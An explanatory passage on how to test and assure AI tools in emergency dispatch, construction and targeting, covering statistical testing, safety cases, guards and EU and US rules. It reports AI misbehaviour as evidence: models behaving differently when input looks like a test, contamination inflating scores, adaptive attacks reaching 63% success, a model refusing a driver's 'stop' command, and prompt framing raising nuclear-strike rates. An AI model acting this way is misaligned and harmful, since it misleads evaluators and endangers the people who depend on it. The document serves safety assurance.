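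Testing and repairing a system becomes less productive over time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had been tested for 22 times the estimated average time to its next failure, and after 130 failures, for 70 times. Common faults appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault. The dispatchers in Arkansas who report their voice agent's mistakes will probably find the common ones first, and the rare ones may be more dangerous.

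Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if a system has run for a year without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another year without failing is only 50%. A supplier's record with other products doesn't help much. If the supplier's development method succeeded in all n earlier projects, the expected chance of success in the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 86% after five successes.

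#### Why a second model adds less than it seems

If a model fails 1% of the time, adding a second one with the same failure rate reduces the rate to 0.01% only if the two fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

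People and software can make the same mistakes. In the Copenhagen recordings, the dispatchers missed 253 of 918 cardiac arrests and the classifier missed 146, including 136 that the dispatchers also missed. If their misses had been independent, the overlap would have been about 40 (253 × 146 / 918). Part of the overlap may come from the classifier using the dispatchers' own conversations as input.

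To show that two systems rarely fail together, testers have to count how often they do. Butler and Finelli point out that this takes as much testing as showing that a single system has the same low failure rate.

#### What follows for AI

Engineers can certify aircraft software because they study how it works as well as testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how this reduces the testing needed. If engineers have good reasons to be 95% confident that a program contains no faults, n hours without a failure can justify expecting about 10n more failure-free hours. Without that knowledge, the same test gives only even odds of another n hours without a failure. An engineer could similarly read the code of a short scaffold calculator, confirm that it divides by four and test only a few loads.

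Nobody can yet read a language model in this way. Its behaviour comes from training, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider its inner workings too opaque to provide the confidence that aircraft engineers start with. They conclude that strong assurance has to come from simpler parts of the system that engineers fully understand and can use to check the AI. They think valid statistical testing might be enough for uses that need only modest confidence, but they don't count the usual AI benchmarks as valid tests.

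Another proposed method is to build confidence in stages. If a few installations run for a year without a failure, that justifies running more in the second year. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has objected that the first users take a greater risk. The method is also sound only if there were good reasons for confidence at the start, and for a language model those reasons are missing.

These arguments are about very low failure rates. Testing can show that a model fails less than 1% of the time or, with more effort, less than 0.1%. A claim of one failure in a million would take about 3 million marked cases, and finding people to mark that many would be hard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

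### Why a pass may not carry over

Even a test with enough cases supports a claim only about the system and conditions it covered. Bloomfield and Rushby list the requirements for a valid test, including cases that match real use, correct marking and a future that resembles the past. Tests of language models can fail to meet these requirements in several ways.

Changes in wording can have a large effect. In Touchent's study, adding an instruction to reason in English more than doubled how often Claude launched a nuclear strike. This is also the easiest of these problems to reduce, because testers can use the exact instructions the product gives its model and take callers' words from real recordings. If the supplier later rewrites the instructions, even slightly, the old result may no longer apply.

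Testers can estimate a model's average failure rate by running it once on each of many randomly chosen cases, even if some answers would change on a second run. But one run on an important case is little evidence that the model handles that case reliably. To show with 95% confidence that the model handles it correctly in more than 99% of runs, testers need 299 runs without a failure. Repeated runs matter for advice to commanders, which often changed from one run to the next in Jensen and colleagues' study.

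Unfamiliar inputs are harder to deal with because testers don't always know what the system will encounter. When they do know, they can recalculate the error rate for their own conditions. For example, Orooje and colleagues' hazard detector missed 6.5% of hazards in clear photographs and 22.8% in blurred ones. If 40% of a site's hazards appear in blurred photographs, the detector should miss about 13% overall (0.6 × 6.5% + 0.4 × 22.8%), twice the rate for clear photographs.

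Updates can make a test obsolete before it ends. The Copenhagen study covered 108,607 calls from 2014, or about 9,000 a month. At that rate, it would take almost four months to collect the 35,000 calls needed for 299 cardiac arrests. If the supplier changes its model every three months, no version will be in use long enough to complete a live test of this size. Zhou notes that changes to the model, its instructions or the documents it searches can alter a product's behaviour without visible changes to the product's code. Google's translations from Somali into English, for example, got much worse between 2023 and 2025. A centre therefore needs to know about each update and be able to rerun an archive of cases before it accepts the new version.

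Reusing an archive creates a different problem if the developer can see it. A model's training data may include published test questions, so the model can repeat an answer without being able to handle a similar new case. Suppose a model fails 10% of new cases, but 30% of the test cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its measured failure rate will be 7%. Even if no version was trained on the test cases, when a developer tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. The safest test uses recent local cases that the supplier has never seen, and an organisation should hold some back for testing later versions.

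The rule of three doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers don't pick cases at random. No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which would put an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate if those scenarios were a random sample of future attacks. But an attacker who fails will change the text and try again, and needs only one version that works. Testers should let skilled attackers adapt to the system and report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate grew from under 5% on one attempt to 63% within 100.

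A model might also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In Touchent's study, some models stopped refusing a nuclear strike when it was presented as a move in a board game, so the setting alone can change a model's behavior. If all the callers in a dispatch test are invented and speak in tidy sentences, a model could answer more carefully than it would on real calls. Testing with real recordings in the same format as live calls, including the noise and interruptions, makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because a tester sees only how the model behaves in the test.

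### People don't take such tests either

One objection is that no dispatcher, engineer or intelligence officer has to pass 299 cases without a mistake. Most would fail. Copenhagen's dispatchers missed 28% of the cardiac arrests in the 2014 recordings, and individual dispatchers handle too few for anyone to measure their miss rates accurately. A dispatcher who handled four arrests every six years, the threshold in the Finnish study of call-takers, would need almost 450 years to handle 299.

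The objection is right that the model should be compared with the staff, since a model that fails a test for a 1% error rate can still do better than they do. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery in 1993, arguing that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons often make mistakes.

Testing whether a model does better than people also takes fewer calls. If the model misses 16 of 100 cardiac arrests, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 23%, which is below the dispatchers' 28%. Collecting 100 arrests takes about 12,000 calls instead of 35,000. This comparison leaves out the uncertainty in the dispatchers' own rate.

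There are still good reasons to test a model more thoroughly than a new employee. If one dispatcher doesn't recognise gasping as a sign of cardiac arrest, her colleagues may still recognise it on their own calls. A model that makes the same mistake will make it on every line it answers, and a supplier may sell it to hundreds of centres. Managers also know from long experience how trained people behave outside an exam, whereas a small change in wording can change a model's answers greatly and unexpectedly.

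The public may also demand that a model do more than match human performance. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster, although Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year. A dispatch centre that takes the same view will need a much larger test than one that only checks whether the model does better than its staff, but it should also count the people who die while it waits for the results.

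## The evidence and rules needed before deployment

A test score shows how often a model's answers are wrong. A dispatch centre also needs to know what happens when the model gives a wrong answer or none, and who will notice in time. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and defence set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

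*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters, such as the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The regulator sets a goal, and operators have to show how they will meet it. This suits AI because detailed technical rules would soon be out of date.

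### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with the intended use and operating limits, which have to match how people actually work. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may give a verbal order and write the prescription later. Software that required an electronic prescription first would follow the official procedure but delay an urgent drug.

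The next step is hazard analysis, in which the team lists the situations that could lead to harm and sets a tolerable rate for each. Another of the paper's examples is a planned satellite system that uses an image classifier to detect wildfires. Its two main hazards are that firefighters miss a real fire or go to one that doesn't exist. To limit missed fires, the system must find 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

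These numbers are design requirements, and nobody has shown that the system meets them. One hazard may need several limits. Here, the 95% requirement covers only fires that the satellite photographs, so a fire that starts just after the satellite passes overhead counts only under the three-hour limit.

A team can't set a limit for a hazard it hasn't thought of, so the safety case also needs evidence that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby write that many large failures happen because engineers define the system too narrowly, as they would have in Minab if they had analyzed only the targeting software.

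The team then changes the design to reduce each hazard and collects evidence that the change worked. Habli and colleagues describe a system trained by trial and error to recommend doses of a drug for sepsis patients. Sudden large changes in dose can be dangerous, and the system recommended them in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. After the developers penalised such changes in training, the system's rate fell to 8%.

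That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and it is an example of residual risk, which is what remains after all the design measures. Someone with the authority to refuse has to decide whether to accept it. The safety case should also state in advance when the operator will withdraw the system, because agreeing on this after an accident is much harder.

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the paper mainly contributes a way to connect arguments that different specialists usually make separately. An ethical argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. A system argument covers the software, its users and their surroundings. Arguments about the models themselves sit below these two, with one template for models trained for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. A dispatch centre could get much of the argument about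 the model from its supplier, but only the centre can describe its own callers and staff.

The ethical argument rules out arrangements that put one group at risk without benefiting it. For example, a dispatch assistant that works only in English might send more ambulances to English speakers, so people who speak other languages would wait longer for the remaining ones. An average over all callers could hide these longer waits.

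Habli and colleagues concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases make regulation more effective, and that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, a problem an official review criticised after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. A dispatch centre can reduce this risk by having someone outside the project look for flaws in the argument, though this costs money and may delay the launch.

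### A safety case for a voice-controlled car

A safety case can also show that a system isn't ready. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines Talk2Drive, open-source research software that lets a driver control a car by voice. Whisper transcribes the driver's words, a language model chooses a command, and the software carries it out.

The team spoke the same 30 commands to versions of the software with four different models. They used a laptop and no moving car.

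| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5 seconds (model only) | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 |

At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 86 metres in 3.1 seconds and almost three kilometres in 105 seconds. The averages for GPT-5.2 and Claude might be acceptable for choosing a car park but not for avoiding a collision.

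The last column shows whether each model's choice agrees with that of a simple program that looks for keywords. That program can be wrong, so agreement is not the same as accuracy. When the driver said "Please speed up", the program chose a lane change to the left. All four models made the same choice and were scored as agreeing.

Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with the request. In another test, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane. Whisper returned an empty transcript, but the software, running Claude, still ordered a lane change to the left.

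Feakins and colleagues built a safety argument around one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two of its causes. The model may not do what the driver intends, or it may respond too late. They couldn't complete the argument for either cause because the delays were too long and it was unclear how a safety monitor would recognise a bad command. The car industry's specification on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, devotes only a few short sections to whether a system follows human intentions.

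The experiment is small, GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the team says the results show only that such failures can happen, not how often. The argument also leaves out other hazards, such as prompt injection. But even a single failure to stop shows that a car needs another way to stop. Feakins and colleagues also describe a problem for carmakers that dispatch centres share. Another company trained the model for general use, and they can't change that training.

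### Designs that rely less on the model

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "guards" for the simpler parts that check an AI system. Developers can use guards to limit the harm a model does without making the model more reliable.

The simplest safeguard is a fixed rule in ordinary software. If the dispatcher enters that the patient isn't breathing normally, the software assigns the highest priority whatever the model suggests. The rule should use the dispatcher's entry instead of the transcript, so that a transcription error can't cause both the model and the rule to fail.

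Another guard hands the call to a person when ordinary software detects a problem, such as the model taking more than five seconds, the caller speaking an untested language or the transcript being empty. A similar guard in Talk2Drive would have caught the lane change that followed an empty transcript. It wouldn't catch a fluent but false transcript, which would pass these checks.

Designers can also prevent the model from taking the most dangerous action. For example, if a dispatch assistant can raise a call's priority but never lower it, neither a mistake nor an attack can make it downgrade a cardiac arrest to a routine visit.

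Finally, the system needs a fallback that works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train, which can fail safely by coming to a halt. A call centre can't do the same, because callers are in danger if nobody answers. Its fallback is to work without the assistant, which requires enough staff and regular practice. A city loses that fallback if it cuts its dispatchers because an assistant handles half the calls.

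Guards work best when the right behaviour is easy to define. Habli and colleagues point out that software usually can't check an image classifier's output during use, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. The same is true of a call summary that leaves out a symptom. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need AI of their own, and suggest adding simpler guards around those.

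### An assistant that suggests call priorities

Suppose a centre receives 200,000 medical calls a year, of which 2,000 are life-threatening. Dispatchers give 200 of those 2,000 too low a priority. The centre wants to add a language model that reads the live transcript and suggests a higher priority if the dispatcher seems to have missed something. The dispatcher decides whether to accept the suggestion.

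The stated use covers voice calls in English or Spanish from people who are with the patient. For all other calls, the screen shows that the assistant is off. This message has to look different from the one shown when the assistant has checked the call and found no reason to raise the priority.

#### Hazards and limits

| Hazard | Tolerable limit | Main design measure |
|---|---|---|
| A life-threatening call keeps too low a priority | Fewer than 200 a year, the number without the assistant | The assistant can't lower a priority |
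| False warnings tie up ambulances | 1,000 false warnings a year | The dispatcher confirms each increase |
| The assistant responds late or not at all | 1% of calls | After five seconds, the screen shows that it is off |
| It works worse in one language | No more missed emergencies in any language than before | It stays off until that language passes its tests |
| A caller's words redirect the model | No priority lowered | The model can only output a priority and has no other tools |

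The assistant can still do harm without lowering any priority, because dispatchers may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the call is safe. Suppose it flags half of the 200 calls that dispatchers misjudge, and they accept 80% of those warnings. That corrects 40% of the mistakes and leaves 120. But if dispatchers ask fewer questions because they expect the assistant to catch their mistakes, they might misjudge 240 calls, which would leave 144 after the same 40% are corrected. The assistant would do more harm than good only if dispatchers misjudged more than 333 calls, because the 60% left uncorrected would then exceed the 200 mistakes they made without it.

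The 80% figure may be too optimistic. If the assistant gives 100 correct warnings and 1,000 false ones a year, only one warning in eleven is right. Dispatchers in Copenhagen had good reason to doubt an alert that was right about twice as often. The centre may therefore need a stricter limit on false warnings than the number of ambulances alone would require.

#### Tests on recorded calls

The centre first runs the assistant on old recordings, cut off when the dispatcher set the priority. It uses hospital and ambulance records to identify which patients were in danger. The sample has to be large enough to measure the error rates in the table, and testers should report results separately for each language and type of call, such as chest pain, stroke and breathing problems in children.

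An average can hide a serious weakness. If nine out of ten emergency calls are in English and the rest are in Spanish, an assistant that recognises 96% of emergencies in English and 70% in Spanish recognises 93.4% overall. The centre could switch it on for English calls, but only if doing so doesn't delay ambulances for Spanish speakers.

Testers should also include calls that describe stabbings and sexual violence, to check whether the model refuses to answer. Other calls should contain corrections, planted instructions, long silences and two people talking at once.

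#### The shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the assistant runs on live calls but dispatchers don't see its suggestions. This reveals problems that tests on recordings can't, such as crashes, busy hours and bad phone lines. In the Copenhagen study, the software missed a quarter of incoming calls because of downtime. An assistant with that record would fail the 1% limit in the table, however good its suggestions were.

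A shadow trial also raises an ethical problem, because it hides correct warnings along with false ones. If the assistant flags a heart attack that the dispatcher has missed, nobody acts on the warning. The centre should therefore decide beforehand how many calls it needs and end the trial when it has them. Running the trial for longer wouldn't show how dispatchers will react to the suggestions, because they don't see them.

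#### A limited release with stopping rules

Next, the assistant shows dispatchers its suggestions on a randomly chosen tenth of calls, and the other calls are used for comparison. Without the assistant, dispatchers would misjudge about 20 life-threatening calls a year in that tenth, or about five every three months.

The centre might decide to pause the release if it finds ten misjudged calls within three months. If the assistant made no difference, chance alone would trigger a pause in about 3% of three-month periods. If the assistant doubled the number of misjudged calls, the rule would still trigger a pause in only 54%. A rule based on missed emergencies alone is therefore slow to detect even a large increase.

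An ambulance crew that finds a patient much sicker than the priority suggested can report it the same day, which gives the centre a faster signal. The centre can also pause the assistant at once if it does not meet the 1% limit, if ambulances reach the most urgent patients later than before, or if a dispatcher says the assistant led her to downgrade a call. The shift supervisor should be able to switch the assistant off without proving that it caused harm.

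#### Monitoring and model changes

After the full release, the centre keeps comparing its calls with hospital records and checks a random sample of calls in which the assistant made no suggestion. Crews keep reporting patients who were sicker than expected. The centre should publish the number of missed emergencies along with the number of calls handled.

Any update can change the results, so the contract should require the supplier to announce each change and keep the old version available until the new one has passed the recorded tests and a short shadow trial. If the supplier retires the old version early, the centre has to work without the assistant until the tests are finished. Otherwise the supplier, rather than the centre that answers the calls, decides when the centre starts using an untested system.

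### Construction and targeting tools

A construction tool is easier to test because many of its answers can be checked in advance. A scaffold calculator can use an expert-checked formula, as Uddin recommends. A hazard detector should be allowed to add hazards to an inspector's list but not to declare a site safe. The contractor has to keep doing the usual inspections because they are the fallback. Britain extended safety cases to high-rise residential buildings after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, so part of the industry already knows the method.

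A targeting tool's safeguards have to work before the strike, because a strike can't be reversed. Ordinary software could block any target that has no recent picture or is near a listed school or hospital until a person has investigated it. This would have helped in Minab only if the list had included the school or the rule had required a picture recent enough to show it. A shadow trial is less useful in war, because the military often can't find out whether a target it didn't strike was correct.

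The ethical argument is much harder for a targeting tool. Callers to an emergency line bear the risk of a mistake but can also benefit from a faster ambulance. Civilians near a target bear the risk and may get no benefit, while the armed forces that accept the residual risk don't bear it. A safety case should state this explicitly, even if only a small group with security clearances will read it.

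### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act is the most specific law on AI in emergency calls. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch or prioritise police, firefighters or medical aid, or to triage emergency patients. The law allows these systems but requires providers to manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It doesn't set a maximum error rate.

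Most of these duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still developing the others.

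According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems for public authorities that are already on the market may have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then. It isn't clear whether replacing one language model with another counts as a significant change. For safety purposes it should, since the new model can make different mistakes.

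#### Which dispatch tools count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives as examples of high-risk systems a program that listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency, and one that only warns staff about an urgent call in the queue. Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't change the classification or free the supplier from the duties that come with it. The guidelines appear to still be a draft, and Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

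The draft places a tool that transcribes calls and picks out keywords outside the high-risk category, because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. This distinction makes sense legally but doesn't reliably separate safe tools from dangerous ones. If the tool transcribes "he isn't breathing" as "he is breathing", the dispatcher may make the same wrong decision as she would after a bad priority suggestion. Translation tools like the one in central Ohio could fall outside the category for the same reason.

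The European Commission's draft limits this problem by treating AI components as one system when a supplier combines them and their joint output influences a decision about a case. A transcriber that feeds a priority assistant would therefore be part of a high-risk system, while the same transcriber sold alone might not be.

A voice assistant on a non-emergency line is also hard to classify, because it isn't meant for emergency calls but has to recognise them. The draft doesn't seem to settle this case, even though a mistake can keep a caller from reaching any human.

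#### Rules that already apply

Since 2 August 2026, people in the EU have had the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An AI-operated phone line must disclose this at the start of the call, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026). An undisclosed voice agent like the one in New Orleans would probably break this rule in the EU. The rule doesn't cover tools that only assist a human who gives the final response, so software that prompts a dispatcher, as in Seattle, might not have to be disclosed.

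The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a centre can test an assistant on recordings fairly freely but should get legal advice before a shadow trial on live calls.

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could use a targeting tool like Maven without meeting the Act's requirements, although the laws of war and its country's own rules would still apply.

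Construction tools fall only partly under the Act. The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the products that must meet the full high-risk rules and left its AI requirements to separate legislation, according to White & Case. They also narrowed the term "safety component". *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that AI used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A foreman's chatbot isn't part of a regulated product, so the high-risk rules probably don't cover it, even if he uses it to check a scaffold. A camera system that evaluates workers' behaviour might be high-risk because it monitors employees, rather than because it could miss an open roof edge.

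#### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in 911 centres. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. It doesn't bind most 911 centres, because cities and counties run them. The Pentagon's testing policies apply to military systems.

State laws on AI mostly address other dangers. California's 2025 law on advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A dispatch assistant that misses one cardiac arrest a week would not reach that threshold, because each miss is a separate incident. On building sites, federal scaffold rules and state licensing of engineers apply to the people responsible, whatever software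 they use.

#### Standards and guidance

Engineering standards describe good practice in more detail than these laws. IEC 61508 covers the safety of electronic control systems in general, and ISO 21448 covers hazards in cars that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a response that comes too late. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. A city could require them in its contract with a dispatch supplier, but it would have to specify how they apply because none was written for emergency calls.

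Emergency centres have some non-binding guidance of their own. CISA's 2025 fact sheet describes uses of AI in American centres. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), says centres will have to review some practices to comply with the Act.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU duty to disclose that a caller is talking to AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
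| EU high-risk duties for emergency-call and triage systems | Law, but applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Law, but applies from 2 August 2028 |
| European Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | Draft from May 2026, not binding |
| European standards for high-risk AI | Voluntary, one published and the rest in development |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies, not local 911 centres |
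| California's SB 53 | Binding on large AI developers, for catastrophic risks |
| IEC 61508, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| CISA and EENA guidance | Voluntary |

The European standards are voluntary. But once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

### When waiting costs lives

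A long test can also lead to deaths that the system would have prevented. If an assistant would reduce misjudged emergencies in the hypothetical centre from 200 to 144 a year, delaying its release by six months for testing would result in 28 more misjudged emergencies, some of which may be fatal.

Whether the test is worth this depends partly on how long a bad system would stay in use. Suppose the assistant might instead raise the number of misjudged emergencies from 200 to 250 a year. If nobody measured this and the centre used it for five years, it would cause 250 extra. If p is the chance that the assistant is harmful, and the test reliably finds out, testing first is better when

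p × 250 > (1 − p) × 28

which is true if p is above about 10%. Few centres could be 90% sure that a new assistant helps, especially given the result of the live trial in Copenhagen.

If the centre monitored the results well enough to stop a harmful assistant after six months, the assistant would cause only 25 extra misjudged emergencies. Testing first would then be better only if p were above about 53%. The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows that a centre that can count its missed emergencies and switch the software off quickly can reasonably start sooner than one that can't. Most centres would still want the tests on recorded calls, which put no caller at risk and may take only weeks if the recordings and hospital records are ready.

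The case for an early start is also stronger when the alternative is no help, as it may be for someone who can only text in Nepali. It is weaker when a cheaper measure, such as the training Oslo gave its dispatchers, could save the same people. Starting early doesn't excuse a failure to track outcomes. Seattle could have recorded from the first day what happened to callers after each nurse-line prompt, without delaying the system.
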